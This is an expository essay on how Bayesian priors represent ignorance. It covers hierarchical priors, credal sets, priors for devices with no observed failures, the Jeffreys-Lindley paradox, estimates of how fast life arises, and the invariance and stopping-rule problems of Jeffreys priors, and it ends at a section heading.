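According to the encyclopedia, resilience does represent the difference in weight, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on a coin with a long record to the same bet on an untossed coin, since both win with a probability of 0.5. Many people show this kind of preference in Ellsberg's choices. A rule that multiplied expected winnings by resilience would rank the bet on the coin with the record higher, but it would not be the Bayesian rule.

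### What the same posterior can hide

Even the full posterior does not show how much of it came from data. Beta(2, 2) may belong to someone who started with a flat prior and saw a head and a tail, or to someone who has seen nothing and thinks that coins tend to be roughly fair. These two people will agree about every future toss, but only the first has tosses to report, and that report would justify a third person with a flat prior in moving to Beta(2, 2). The same goes for Beta(501, 501), which is just as narrow when someone asserts it without data.

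Defenders can reply that a posterior is meant to guide predictions and choices, and that anyone who wants to know how it was reached should keep the data too. That is sensible, and statisticians commonly report their priors and data for this reason. But the width of a posterior then does not by itself measure the weight of evidence, because the reader also has to know how much of the narrowness came from the prior.

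A harder case involves two untossed coins. The first comes from a machine whose builders have shown that it draws each coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. Nobody knows anything about where the second came from. A Bayesian who uses the flat prior for ignorance will give both coins Beta(1, 1) and update identically on the same tosses. But the flat distribution is a well-supported fact about how the machine makes coins, while for the second coin it stands in for missing facts.

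A richer model can separate them if we ask about a second coin from the same source. Suppose the unknown source is a machine with two possible settings, each with a prior of 1/2. One setting favours heads and draws each coin's chance of heads, p, from the density 2p. The other favours tails and draws p from the density 2(1 − p). The two densities average to 1 at every p, so a single coin from this machine still has the flat prior.

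If one coin from each machine is tossed ten times and lands heads every time, the probability that the same coin lands heads again is 11/12 in both cases. The probabilities for a fresh coin differ. For the tested machine, the probability of heads stays at 0.5, because the builders had already established how the machine makes coins and one coin adds nothing to that knowledge. For the unknown machine, ten heads are eleven times as probable on the setting that favours heads as on the other. The probability of that setting therefore rises from 1/2 to 11/12, and the probability that a fresh coin lands heads rises from 0.5 to 23/36, or about 0.64.

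So ordinary probability can express the difference between a known source and an unknown one, through the effect that evidence about one coin has on the probabilities for another. This requires a new prior one level up, which here gave two machine settings a probability of 1/2 each. That 1/2 could reflect a factory known to build both kinds of machine in equal numbers, or only that nobody knows the setting. To separate those cases, we would need a second machine from the same factory and a prior over factories.

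### Priors on priors

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, made two objections in 1954 to the probabilities of probabilities that such hierarchical models use. Once we allow a second level, nothing seems to stop us from adding a third and a fourth. And we can always average over the upper levels, which leaves a single probability like the one we started with. For predictions about one coin, a hierarchical model is therefore just another prior on the coin's chance.

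Some writers put something other than a probability on the second level. Cattaneo writes in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 a set of probability functions together with a measure of how reliable each one is. He complains that this measure lacks both a clear interpretation and a definite mathematical form. I. J. Good had used an ordinary probability on the second level in 1965, which avoids that difficulty but brings back Savage's problem.

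*Representing credal imprecision* (Lassiter, 2019) gives the fullest defence of hierarchical models as an account of ignorance. Lassiter compares a football match between two teams you know are evenly matched with a match between two teams you have never heard of. In both cases, most people would give each team a 50% probability of winning. Joyce had objected that people who know nothing should not have "extremely definite beliefs". Lassiter answers that the belief about the unknown teams is not definite, because the 50% comes from averaging over a great deal of uncertainty about their skill.

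In his illustrative model, each team's skill comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team's performance in a match varies around its skill with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the better performance wins. For two unknown teams, the difference between their performances has a standard deviation of about 1.4. After each has won 15 of their 30 matches, that standard deviation falls to about 0.15. Each team's probability of winning is 0.5 in both cases.

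With these numbers, the upper level of the model assumes that skills differ far more between teams than performances differ between matches. In about nine pairings out of ten, one team would therefore beat the other at least 90% of the time. A single win by one of two unknown teams raises its probability of winning the rematch from 0.5 to about 0.96, compared with 0.667 for the coin with the flat prior. Lassiter chose simple values as an illustration, not as facts about football. But any hierarchical model needs some such values, and the probabilities in two models that start from the same 0.5 can change at very different speeds as evidence comes in.

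Lassiter also tries to explain why people who know two teams to be equal will say so, while people who know neither team will say "I don't know". He uses the example of two German cities known only as A and B. People asked which is larger have the same distribution for the size of each and cannot tell them apart, so "I don't know" is the natural answer. This explanation needs some refinement, because two teams that have each won 15 of 30 matches also have identical distributions for skill, yet the right answer there is that they are about equal. The cases differ in how widely the difference between the two quantities might vary, which a hierarchical model represents.

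Lassiter concedes that Joyce has a stronger objection. A single prior fixes in advance how a person will respond to every possible run of evidence, and someone without evidence has no grounds for choosing one such policy over another. Lassiter grants, for the sake of argument, that no principle picks out a uniquely rational prior, but replies that nobody can learn without making some assumptions and that evolution has probably equipped people with useful ones. A newborn who waited for a justification before adopting a prior would never learn anything. This is a good practical reason to have a prior, but an arbitrary prior still does not describe ignorance.

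### Low probability and unfavourable evidence

When ignorance covers many possibilities, each gets a probability close to zero, as it would if the evidence counted strongly against it. Norton (2010) argues in *Cosmic Confusions* that Bayesians therefore cannot separate evidence that fails to support a hypothesis from evidence that counts against it.

Norton's example is Planck's constant, h, which sets the scale of quantum effects. In one hypothetical theory, other universes have the same laws as ours but different values of h, and nothing indicates what those values are. In another, universes arise through a random process, and a law of nature spreads the probability of h over a wide range. Under the second theory, h is very unlikely to fall in any particular small interval, and we have good evidence that it falls outside. Under the first theory, we have no evidence either way. But a Bayesian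 who represents this lack of evidence by a broad distribution also gives the small interval a low probability and, by additivity, its complement a high one.

Bayesians can reply that they usually measure the effect of evidence by how much it changes a probability, so unfavourable evidence lowers the probability and neutral evidence leaves it unchanged. The low probability under the silent theory was there from the start, and no evidence produced it. Norton answers that he is concerned with the total support that the background knowledge gives to a proposition, not with the effect of the latest evidence. He wants a neutral starting point, which a probability cannot provide.

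A law that fixes the distribution of h is like the tested coin machine, and the silent theory is like the machine with unknown settings. A Bayesian could therefore distinguish the two theories by how much the value of h in one universe would help predict its value in another. That would require a prior over possible laws, and no data would ever correct this prior, since nobody can visit a second universe. Still, assigning a low number is not simply a mistake, because hardly anyone would accept an even-money bet that h lies in a tiny interval chosen at random, under either theory.

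Norton's case is stronger when people reason from such numbers. He describes a mistake he calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy, in which people combine many possibilities with neutral support and treat the whole as strongly supported. He finds it in the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument that there is very probably something rather than nothing. Van Inwagen argues that there are infinitely many ways for something to exist and at most one way for nothing to exist, so if all of them are equally probable, the probability of nothing is zero. The argument reaches this conclusion by counting possibilities about which nobody has any evidence.

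Norton also shows how arbitrary opinion can come to look like knowledge. Suppose a cosmic parameter can take any of an infinite list of values, and a person who knows nothing about it gives the 135th value a prior of 0.00095 and the 136th a prior of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. Their posterior probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the same 19 to 1 ratio as the priors, because none of the evidence favoured one over the other.

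A smoother prior avoids this particular result. If the kth value has a prior of 1/(k(k+1)), the priors still sum to 1, and the 135th value ends up with a posterior of 0.504. But this prior makes the first value about 500,000 times as probable as the thousandth before there is any evidence. Because the probabilities sum to 1, they must shrink towards zero along the list, so every prior of this kind makes some values far more probable than others without evidence.

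Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, accepts Norton's criticism of single priors but not the conclusion that Bayesians must give up probability. He begins with the number of words in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. If 20,000 totals seem equally plausible, the claim that the play has exactly 16,633 words gets a probability of 1/20,000. The claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet* also gets a very low probability, but only this second claim would be astonishing if it turned out to be true.

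The example is less damaging than it looks, because a distribution contains more than the probability of one answer. Every other word count was as improbable as 16,633, so no total would have been surprising, whereas the claim about the screenplay was far less probable than its denial. Theories that predict the observed value are a more serious problem. If a theory gives a probability of 0.1 to a total of 16,633 words, observing that total multiplies the theory's probability by 2,000 relative to a rival that spreads its probability evenly over all 20,000 totals. That factor depends on how many totals seemed plausible to someone who had no idea of the answer.

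Benétreau-Dupin sees similar reasoning in the physicist Steven Weinberg's work on the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. Galaxies and observers can exist only if it falls within a certain range. Weinberg assumed that all values within the range were equally probable beforehand and weighted each by the number of galaxies it would allow. This turned a flat prior into a prediction with a clear peak. Many physicists regarded the result as a success because the median prediction was about 20 times the value later observed, while estimates from existing theories were too large by some 120 powers of ten.

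The alternative is to represent ignorance by a credal set, a set of probability functions that together describe one state of belief. For the silent theory about h, some members favour a given interval and others disfavour it. For the theory with the random process, the set has a single member, which gives the interval a low probability. Neutral and unfavourable evidence are then represented differently. Norton had objected to such sets, arguing that ignorance is not "the maintaining of all possible beliefs at once" but the maintaining of none. Benétreau-Dupin replies that a person with a credal set believes only what is common to all the functions in it, and does not hold the opinion that each one represents.

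How much this changes Weinberg's argument depends on the rule for comparing options. Interval dominance, a very strict rule, ranks one option above another only if the first's lowest expected value exceeds the second's highest. With that rule and a wide enough set of priors, no observed value of the constant would support the prediction. Benétreau-Dupin admits that the rule is often too demanding to be useful. Under weaker rules, the observation still confirms the theory, though less strongly than with a single flat prior.

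His definition of ignorance raises another problem. If one member of the set gives an uncertain proposition a credence of x, the definition requires some member to give it 1 − x. He accepts that a set containing only 0.49 and 0.51 therefore represents ignorance better than one containing 0.1 and 0.8. But credences of 0.49 and 0.51 would suit a coin that people have tossed thousands of times. The definition requires only that the credences be balanced, so the width of the set has to represent how much evidence there is.

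The widest set contains every probability function and meets all of Norton's requirements, but Benétreau-Dupin rejects it because nobody who starts from it can learn. He prefers sets that leave out the extremes. One of his examples, for three possibilities, is a set of three functions, each giving 0.9 to a different possibility and 0.05 to each of the others. This set favours none of the three possibilities and can respond to evidence. Someone still has to choose 0.05 instead of 0.01 or 0.2, and complete ignorance gives no reason for that choice either.

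## How far the prior decides the answer when data are few

When data are few, how much the prior matters depends on the question. Two people with different priors can look at the same data and agree closely about the likely size of an effect, yet disagree greatly about whether the effect exists.

### No failures so far

Suppose a device has worked in all of n trials and we want the probability that it fails in the next one. With a Beta(a, b) prior for the chance of failure, that probability is a/(a+b+n). The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 1/(n+2). Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives 0.5/(n+1). After ten trials without a failure, the probability is 0.083 with the flat prior and 0.045 with the Jeffreys prior.

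As trials without a failure accumulate, the estimates of the failure probability under the flat and Jeffreys priors both shrink, and the gap between them goes to zero. But the flat-prior estimate divided by the Jeffreys estimate is 2(n+1)/(n+2) after n trials, which rises from 1.83 after ten trials towards 2. For rare events this ratio matters more than the gap. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a company planning a million uses would expect about 100 failures with the flat prior and about 50 with the Jeffreys prior.

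The disagreement lasts however many trials are run, because with no observed failures the numerator contains only the imaginary failures in the prior. The two answers converge as failures accumulate. With ten failures in 1,000 trials, they differ by less than 5%. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) tried both priors on medical monitoring data and found similar results. One of its series ends at 44 out of 100, where the two priors give predictions less than 0.001 apart.

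*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the flat prior as a common choice in safety work and its starting mean of 1/2 as generally conservative. This is reasonable when overestimating failures is the safer mistake. The same prior would be optimistic if the event were a cure.

Both priors also give zero probability to a device that can never fail, because they spread probability smoothly over all chances of failure. No record of success can raise that probability. In 1961 Harold Jeffreys, after whom the Jeffreys prior is named, proposed a different prior that sets aside some probability for "never fails" and "always fails". *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) works out one version, with 1/4 on each extreme and the rest spread evenly. Under this version, after n trials without a failure, the probability that the device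 never fails is (n+1)/(n+3), or 0.85 after ten trials.

| Trials without a failure | Flat prior | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 on each extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 78 |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 202 | 1 in 5,253 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 502,503 |

The table shows the probability of failure in the next trial. As successes accumulate, the probabilities given by the flat prior and by the prior with extra weight on the extremes move further apart in relative terms. Which prior is better depends on whether the device could be incapable of failing, which an engineer may know something about but a completely ignorant person does not.

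### What a flat prior implies about an effect

The particle physicist Robert Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, gives "A noninformative prior probability density contains no information" as an example of a confused statement. The confusion is easy to see when a quantity, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure, has no natural limits.

Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, imagine an experiment whose estimate is one standard error above zero. The standard error, s, measures how much such estimates typically vary from one experiment to the next. Most researchers would call this weak evidence, because the usual 95% interval runs from about −s to 3s, which includes zero. But with a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve with mean s and standard deviation s, and 84% of it lies above zero. Anyone who accepted this posterior should be willing to bet at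 5 to 1 that the effect is positive. For an estimate two standard errors above zero, the probability of a positive effect is 39/40.

The calculation is correct, so if 84% seems too high, the problem must be the prior. A flat prior treats enormous effects as being as plausible as small ones. If we cut it off at 100 standard errors on either side of zero, it gives only a 1% probability that the true effect is within one standard error of zero.

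Gelman and Yao note that researchers usually plan studies just large enough to detect the effects they hope for, so true effects tend to be about as large as the standard error, s, or smaller. They suggest that a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s may be a more reasonable prior than a flat one. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, the posterior then has mean s/2 and standard deviation s/√2, and the probability of a positive effect falls from 84% to 76%. If true effects do follow this bell curve, someone who repeatedly risks $5 to win $1 by betting that such effects are positive will lose about 44 cents per bet on average.

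*A default prior for regression coefficients* (2018) recommends the same bell curve, on the grounds that a flat prior exaggerates both the size of an effect and the evidence about its sign. Oddly, the width of this default prior depends on the experiment. A study with four times as many patients has half the standard error, so a researcher who planned it would start with a narrower prior about the same drug. That width may reasonably summarize how people design studies, but it does not describe what anyone knows about the drug.

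### When a clue makes predictions worse

A flat prior can also lead people to learn from noise. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The address may be related to the disease, but the doctor has no idea how. Many doctors would ignore the address, and the paper shows that this can be better than using it to update a noninformative prior.

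Grünwald and Halpern give a numerical example with two equally common outcomes, 0 and 1, and a worthless clue. Wrongly predicting 1 carries a loss of 1.4, and wrongly predicting 0 carries a loss of 1. Someone who ignores the clue should always predict 0, which is wrong half the time and gives an average loss of 0.5. A Bayesian puts flat priors on how often the clue accompanies each outcome and updates on four past cases. Sometimes a chance pattern in those cases makes the clue look useful enough to switch to predicting 1. Grünwald and Halpern report that this happens about 35% of the time and raises the average loss by about 14%. Counting the cases from their formula gives 28% and 11%. Using the Jeffreys prior changes little.

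These priors cause trouble because they give zero probability to the clue being exactly irrelevant. Grünwald and Halpern note that a Bayesian who gave that possibility a prior probability of one half would do better.

Their example also assumes a truth that suits their point. If the clue were a perfect guide, four cases would be enough for the Bayesian to predict correctly every time, while the person who ignores the clue would still lose 0.5 on average. So updating risks a small loss for the chance of a large gain. By a classic theorem, people who judge by their own prior never expect free information to hurt them. The example therefore matters mainly for people who adopt a flat prior for convenience without believing it. Grünwald and Halpern suspect that many statisticians do this.

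### Widening a vague prior

Researchers often ask whether an effect exists. A Bayesian can compare the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero with the hypothesis that it is not, using a prior for its possible sizes. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

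In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley showed that an ordinary significance test can reject "no effect" when the Bayes factor strongly favours it. As Cousins (2013) recounts in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Maurice Bartlett soon noticed that Lindley had left out the width of the prior. Suppose the prior for the size of the effect is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ much larger than the standard error s. If the estimate is z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is approximately

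(τ/s) × exp(−z²/2).

Doubling τ doubles this number, and τ has no upper limit, so a wide enough prior turns any result into support for "no effect", however far the estimate is from zero. This happens because the total probability is always 1, so spreading it over a wider range leaves less of it near the value researchers observed. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that in the limit of infinite width, the comparison favours "no effect" whatever the data.

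Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, shows that priors of ordinary width can reverse the conclusion. In his main example, the average of 50 measurements is about 0.28, which is two standard errors above zero. The table applies his exact formula to four prior widths, starting from a probability of 1/2 that there is no effect.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated effect, if there is one | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect |
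|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.274 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.280 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.283 | 9.6 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.283 | 96 | 0.99 |

Analysts who choose 0.8 and 1.5 do reach opposite conclusions, as Lovric stresses, but both factors are so close to 1 that neither analyst has learned much. The lower rows are more worrying because the estimated effect hardly changes while the probability that there is no effect rises to 99%. Someone who checks only that the estimate is stable would miss that rise.

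Collecting more data does not stop the answer from depending on the prior. In another of Lovric's examples, the average of 5,000 measurements is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the Bayes factor rises from 0.62 to 20.7 as the prior's standard deviation increases from 0.05 to 2.

Defenders can reply that a theory allowing almost any effect has predicted little, so it should gain less support when an effect is found. This reply works when a theory sets the prior's width. But someone who has no idea of the answer has no reason to choose one width over another, as with the range of possible word counts for *The Tempest*, and making the prior vaguer only adds to the support for "no effect".

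Cousins argues that particle physicists often believe an effect is zero to a precision far beyond anything they can measure. This is his answer to the objection that no effect is ever exactly zero, so nobody should test that hypothesis.

A different shape of prior makes the problem milder. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the effect's size, between a lower limit a and an upper limit b that somebody still has to choose. The Bayes factor then depends on the prior's width through the logarithm of b/a. If b is 1,000 times a, raising b tenfold changes the factor by about a third instead of multiplying it by ten.

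Other statisticians report results for many priors instead of one. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) recommends giving the Bayes factor as a function over whole classes of priors. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, does something similar on a small scale, comparing several kinds of conversation with a baseline under prior standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40. For one kind of conversation, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference rises from 4.56 to 9.11 and then 17.70. The direction of each comparison stays the same at all three widths, so the evidence supports the direction better than it supports any particular strength. Two other papers from 2026, *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* and *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, deal with making such checks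 more efficient.

### How easily life arises

Life's early start on Earth may be only weak evidence that life arises easily, though many people have taken it as a sign that it does. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, but observers who could think about the question took billions of years more to evolve. If evolution always takes that long, only planets where life started early would have observers by now, so an early start would not be surprising even if life hardly ever arises.

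Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, assume that life arises at a constant average rate of λ times per billion years on a planet like the young Earth. In the set of dates they call "optimistic", life appeared within 0.2 billion years and had to appear within 3 billion for us to be here. Given that it appeared in time, the probability that it did so as early as it did is

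[1 − exp(−0.2λ)] / [1 − exp(−3λ)].

This is close to 1 for very high rates and close to 0.2/3, or 1/15, for very low ones. The early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most 15. With other dates this factor ranges from 1.1 to 300, but 300 requires life to have appeared within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

Spiegel and Turner try three priors, with rates of up to 1,000 per billion years. One is flat in the rate, one in its logarithm and one in the average waiting time, which is 1/λ. The last two have a lower limit of 0.001 per billion years. Applying their formula gives these probabilities that the rate is below 1 per billion years:

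| Flat prior on | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| The logarithm of the rate | 50% | 9% |
| The average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Spiegel and Turner themselves report about 12% for the logarithmic prior, which they think best represents ignorance of the rate. A flat prior on the rate and a flat prior on the waiting time lead to near-certainty in opposite directions, though both look neutral, and the evidence barely changes either result. The evidence changes the result more under the logarithmic prior, but that prior needs a lower limit on the rate. Lowering that limit to 10⁻²², roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, raises the 9% to 38%.

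In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start on Earth that life is probably common on similar planets. Spiegel and Turner trace that result to an unstated flat prior on the probability that life arises within a billion years. Before any data are considered, such a prior gives a 90% probability that at least a tenth of Earth-like planets develop life in that time.

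In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping tries to avoid the prior on rates by comparing only very fast with very slow origins of life, because within each group the exact rate makes almost no difference to the probability of the evidence. His model also treats the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown. The evidence favours a fast origin by a factor of at least 2.8 with undisputed microfossils, and at least 8.7 with older but disputed chemical traces. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping uses a newer estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. This raises the factor to 13, past the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. Kipping cautions that the date may prove wrong and that planets like Earth may be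 rare.

Kipping's factor of 13 and Spiegel and Turner's 15 represent evidence of about the same strength. A factor of 13 makes a fast origin 13 times as probable as a slow one only if the prior odds are even. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against a fast origin, the same factor reduces them to about 77 to 1 against. The comparison leaves out intermediate rates, which Kipping considers unlikely because they would require the laws of nature to be finely tuned.

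More recent papers still disagree. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should evaluate the evidence from the standpoint of Earth before life began, which would remove the selection effect, and finds a factor above 10 in favor of a fast origin. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the selection effect and conclude that very low rates remain possible. They also show that two rival formulas for the strength of the evidence, one of them a simplified version of Kipping's, are compatible. The formulas differ in which facts count as data and which the prior already includes. Better data would help more than these refinements. According to Spiegel and Turner, for example, finding a second, independent origin of life on Mars would make very low rates much less probable.

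### How working Bayesians choose and check priors

Robust Bayesian analysis repeats a calculation for every prior in some class and reports the range of answers. For a device with ten successes and no failures, the priors Beta(a, a) with a between 0.1 and 1 give probabilities of failure from 0.01 to 0.08. If the whole range leads to the same decision, the choice of prior within the class does not matter. But someone has to choose the class, and including all possible priors gives no guidance.

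Weakly informative priors, such as Gelman and Yao's bell curve of width s, give little probability to absurd values but otherwise leave the question open. They work well for people who know roughly what sizes are plausible, but a completely ignorant person would lack that knowledge.

A prior predictive check calculates what data a prior leads one to expect. The flat prior for a device's chance of failure makes every number of failures in 1,000 trials equally probable. It therefore gives about a 50% probability that the device fails in more than half the trials, a prediction most engineers would immediately reject.

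These checks are especially useful in complicated models, where many weak priors can combine into a strong one. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, an online post, describes a model in which each patient's chance of survival depends on many characteristics in an unknown and possibly irregular way. The model's estimate of the overall survival rate stays near 0.5 even after 80 of 100 patients survive.

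Suppose, as a simplification, that there are 10,000 equally common kinds of patient, each with its own independent flat prior on the chance of survival. Before any data, the average survival rate is almost certainly within 0.01 of 0.5, because the individual uncertainties cancel out. If doctors then observe 100 patients of different kinds and 80 survive, the estimated average rises only to 0.501. A single flat prior on the overall rate would give 0.79. The post suggests first drawing the overall rate from a flat prior and then drawing the individual chances to match it. That solves this problem, but according to the post, it is doubtful that anyone could do the same for every subgroup doctors might ask about.

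Gelman and Yao recommend these checks but admit that the checks conflict with the usual justification for Bayesian methods. Under conditionalization, people cannot replace a prior just because they dislike its consequences.

Another option is to ask experts, which statisticians call elicitation. An engineer might say that a device's chance of failure is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 1,000. Beta(1, 693) and Beta(0.5, 227) both fit this answer, but after ten successes they give failure probabilities of 0.0014 and 0.0021. Because one answer doesn't determine a prior, statisticians usually ask for several points on the distribution. In this example, ten trials hardly change the engineer's opinion, so the result depends almost entirely on the engineer's judgement. Gelman and Yao doubt that people can put everything they know into a prior, since anyone who could do that could also look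 at the data and write down the posterior without using Bayes's rule. Some researchers now ask language models for priors, which adds the risk that the data were in the model's training set and the analysis therefore counts them twice.

Power-scaling is a quick test of how much a prior matters. It raises the prior density to a power slightly above or below 1, which makes the prior stronger or weaker, and checks how far the posterior moves. For a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior and ten successes, a power of 1.25 lowers the probability of failure from 0.045 to 0.035, and a power of 0.8 raises it to 0.054, so the prior matters here. The test cannot detect the influence of a flat prior, because a constant density raised to any power is still constant.

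## Jeffreys priors and other rules for neutral priors

Spiegel and Turner's three priors on the rate at which life arises gave opposite answers because each was flat on a different scale. As Cousins points out, every smooth prior on a single quantity is flat on some scale, so choosing a prior amounts to choosing a scale. Harold Jeffreys published a rule in 1946 that uses the statistical model to choose the scale. The rule gives equivalent priors whichever scale it is applied on, so Manchingal and colleagues are wrong to object that its priors change with the scale. The rule does have faults, some of them serious.

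### Fisher information

Jeffreys's rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how well data can separate neighbouring values of an unknown quantity. Let P(x | θ) be the probability of a result x if the unknown quantity has the value θ. The Fisher information is

I(θ) = average of [d/dθ log P(x | θ)]²,

where the average runs over all the results x that could occur, weighted by their probabilities under θ. It is large when a small change in θ would noticeably change how probable the results are.

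For one toss of a coin with chance p of heads, the logarithm is log p for heads and log(1−p) for tails. The derivatives are 1/p and −1/(1−p). Squaring them and weighting by the probabilities of heads and tails gives

I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1−p) × 1/(1−p)² = 1/[p(1−p)].

The Fisher information from one toss is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with a 0.01 chance of heads. For either coin, n tosses give n times as much information as one.

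*Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2023) explains the square root of the Fisher information as a measure of distance. Adding it up over a range of values gives a length L, and the data can distinguish about L values in that range. For 100 coin tosses, the range of possible chances of heads, from 0 to 1, has a length of about 31. The step from 0.50 to 0.51 has a length of only 0.2, while the step from 0 to 0.01 has a length of 2. It is therefore much easier to tell a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads 1% of the time than to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

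### Why the Jeffreys prior does not depend on the scale

The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, so it gives equal probability to ranges that contain equally many distinguishable values of θ. With several unknowns, I is a matrix, and the rule uses the square root of its determinant.

Suppose someone describes the same unknown by another quantity φ, which is a smooth one-to-one function of θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to φ is the derivative with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring, averaging and taking the root gives

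√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

This is also the standard formula for converting a probability density from θ to φ, so applying the rule directly to φ gives the same prior as applying it to θ and then converting the result.

We can check this with the odds of heads, r = p/(1−p). For the chance p, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), so p is below 1/4 with probability 1/3. For the odds, it gives a density proportional to 1/[√r (1+r)], so r is below 1/3, the same event, with probability 1/3. Flat priors give this event different probabilities, 1/4 if the prior is flat on the chance and 1/300 if it is flat on odds from 0 to 100.

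Jeffreys priors are invariant under reparameterization. The flat prior is not, as *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) correctly states. Manchingal and colleagues wrongly write in the position paper that priors such as Jeffreys's "are not invariant under reparameterization", and Manchingal repeats the claim in the thesis. The same sentence of the position paper correctly objects that Jeffreys priors can be improper and can violate the likelihood principle.

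Jeffreys's rule does not meet every demand for invariance, however. Norton requires a completely ignorant person to use the same function as a prior under every equally good description, which no prior can achieve. Jeffreys requires only that the priors under different descriptions give the same events the same probabilities. His rule meets this weaker requirement because it uses a fact about the situation, namely how the data arise.

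Cousins notes that, oddly, the Jeffreys prior for a particle's mass depends on the detector. The prior is flat in the mass if the error in measuring the mass is equally large for all masses, and flat in the squared mass if the error in measuring the square is equally large for all its values. The same would happen at van Fraassen's cube factory. An inspector who measures edges with constant error would give a probability of 1/2 to an edge under 1 cm, while one who measures the areas of faces with constant error would give 1/4. Each could change units or scales without changing that probability, but the two would disagree about the same cubes before either had measured one.

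### The Jeffreys prior for a coin

For a coin tossed a fixed number of times, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), with density

1/[π√(p(1−p))].

The Jeffreys prior for a coin's probability of heads is U-shaped, lowest at 0.5 and rising without limit towards 0 and 1. About 13% of the probability lies within 0.01 of one of the ends, compared with 2% under the flat prior. About 6% lies between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 10% under the flat prior. Someone whose beliefs matched this prior would think a coin was twice as likely to land the same way at least 99% of the time as to be roughly fair. After seeing a single head, they would give the next head a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.67 under the flat prior.

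This might be a sensible opinion about a machine part that usually either works or does not, but it is a strange one about coins. Jeffreys did not always follow the rule. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009) reports that he found the flat prior for a chance "rather unsatisfactory", along with the even more extreme prior proportional to 1/[p(1−p)]. But when several rules for a correlation coefficient gave different priors, he admitted that he could not call any of them better than the flat one.

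### When the prior depends on when you stop

The Fisher information is an average over all the results that an experiment could have produced, so it depends on the experimenter's plan. Suppose a coin lands tails nine times and then heads. One experimenter had planned exactly ten tosses, and another had planned to stop at the first head. The second plan takes 1/p tosses on average, so its Fisher information is

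(1/p) × 1/[p(1−p)] = 1/[p²(1−p)].

In *Non-informative priors do not exist*, Bernardo (1997) gives the square root as the usual recommended prior for this kind of experiment.

| Plan | Jeffreys prior, up to a constant | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten tosses | p^(−1/2) × (1−p)^(−1/2) | Beta(1.5, 9.5) | 0.136 |
| Stop at the first head | p^(−1) × (1−p)^(−1/2) | Beta(1, 9.5) | 0.095 |

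The two experimenters saw the same results from the same coin, but one estimates the chance of heads at 0.136 and the other at 0.095. With the flat prior, both would estimate 0.167.

This breaks the likelihood principle, which holds that two results are equivalent evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods are proportional. The likelihood of one head and nine tails is 10p(1−p)^9 under the first plan, because the head could have come on any of the ten tosses, and p(1−p)^9 under the second. The factor of 10 does not depend on p, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes's rule, and anyone with a fixed prior obeys the principle automatically. The Jeffreys prior breaks it because the prior changes with the plan.

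Many statisticians reject the likelihood principle, so they would not consider this a fault in itself. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the prior to describe ignorance. Deciding when to stop tossing gives no information about the coin, so a description of what someone knows about it should not change with that decision.

Bernardo replies that the posterior from such a prior shows what one could conclude if one's prior knowledge were of the kind that lets the data dominate, and that the prior was never meant to be an honest report of opinion. The kind of prior knowledge that the data can easily dominate depends on the experiment, so the conclusion may change when the experiment does. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the prior describes anyone's state of knowledge about the coin.

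### Priors with infinite mass

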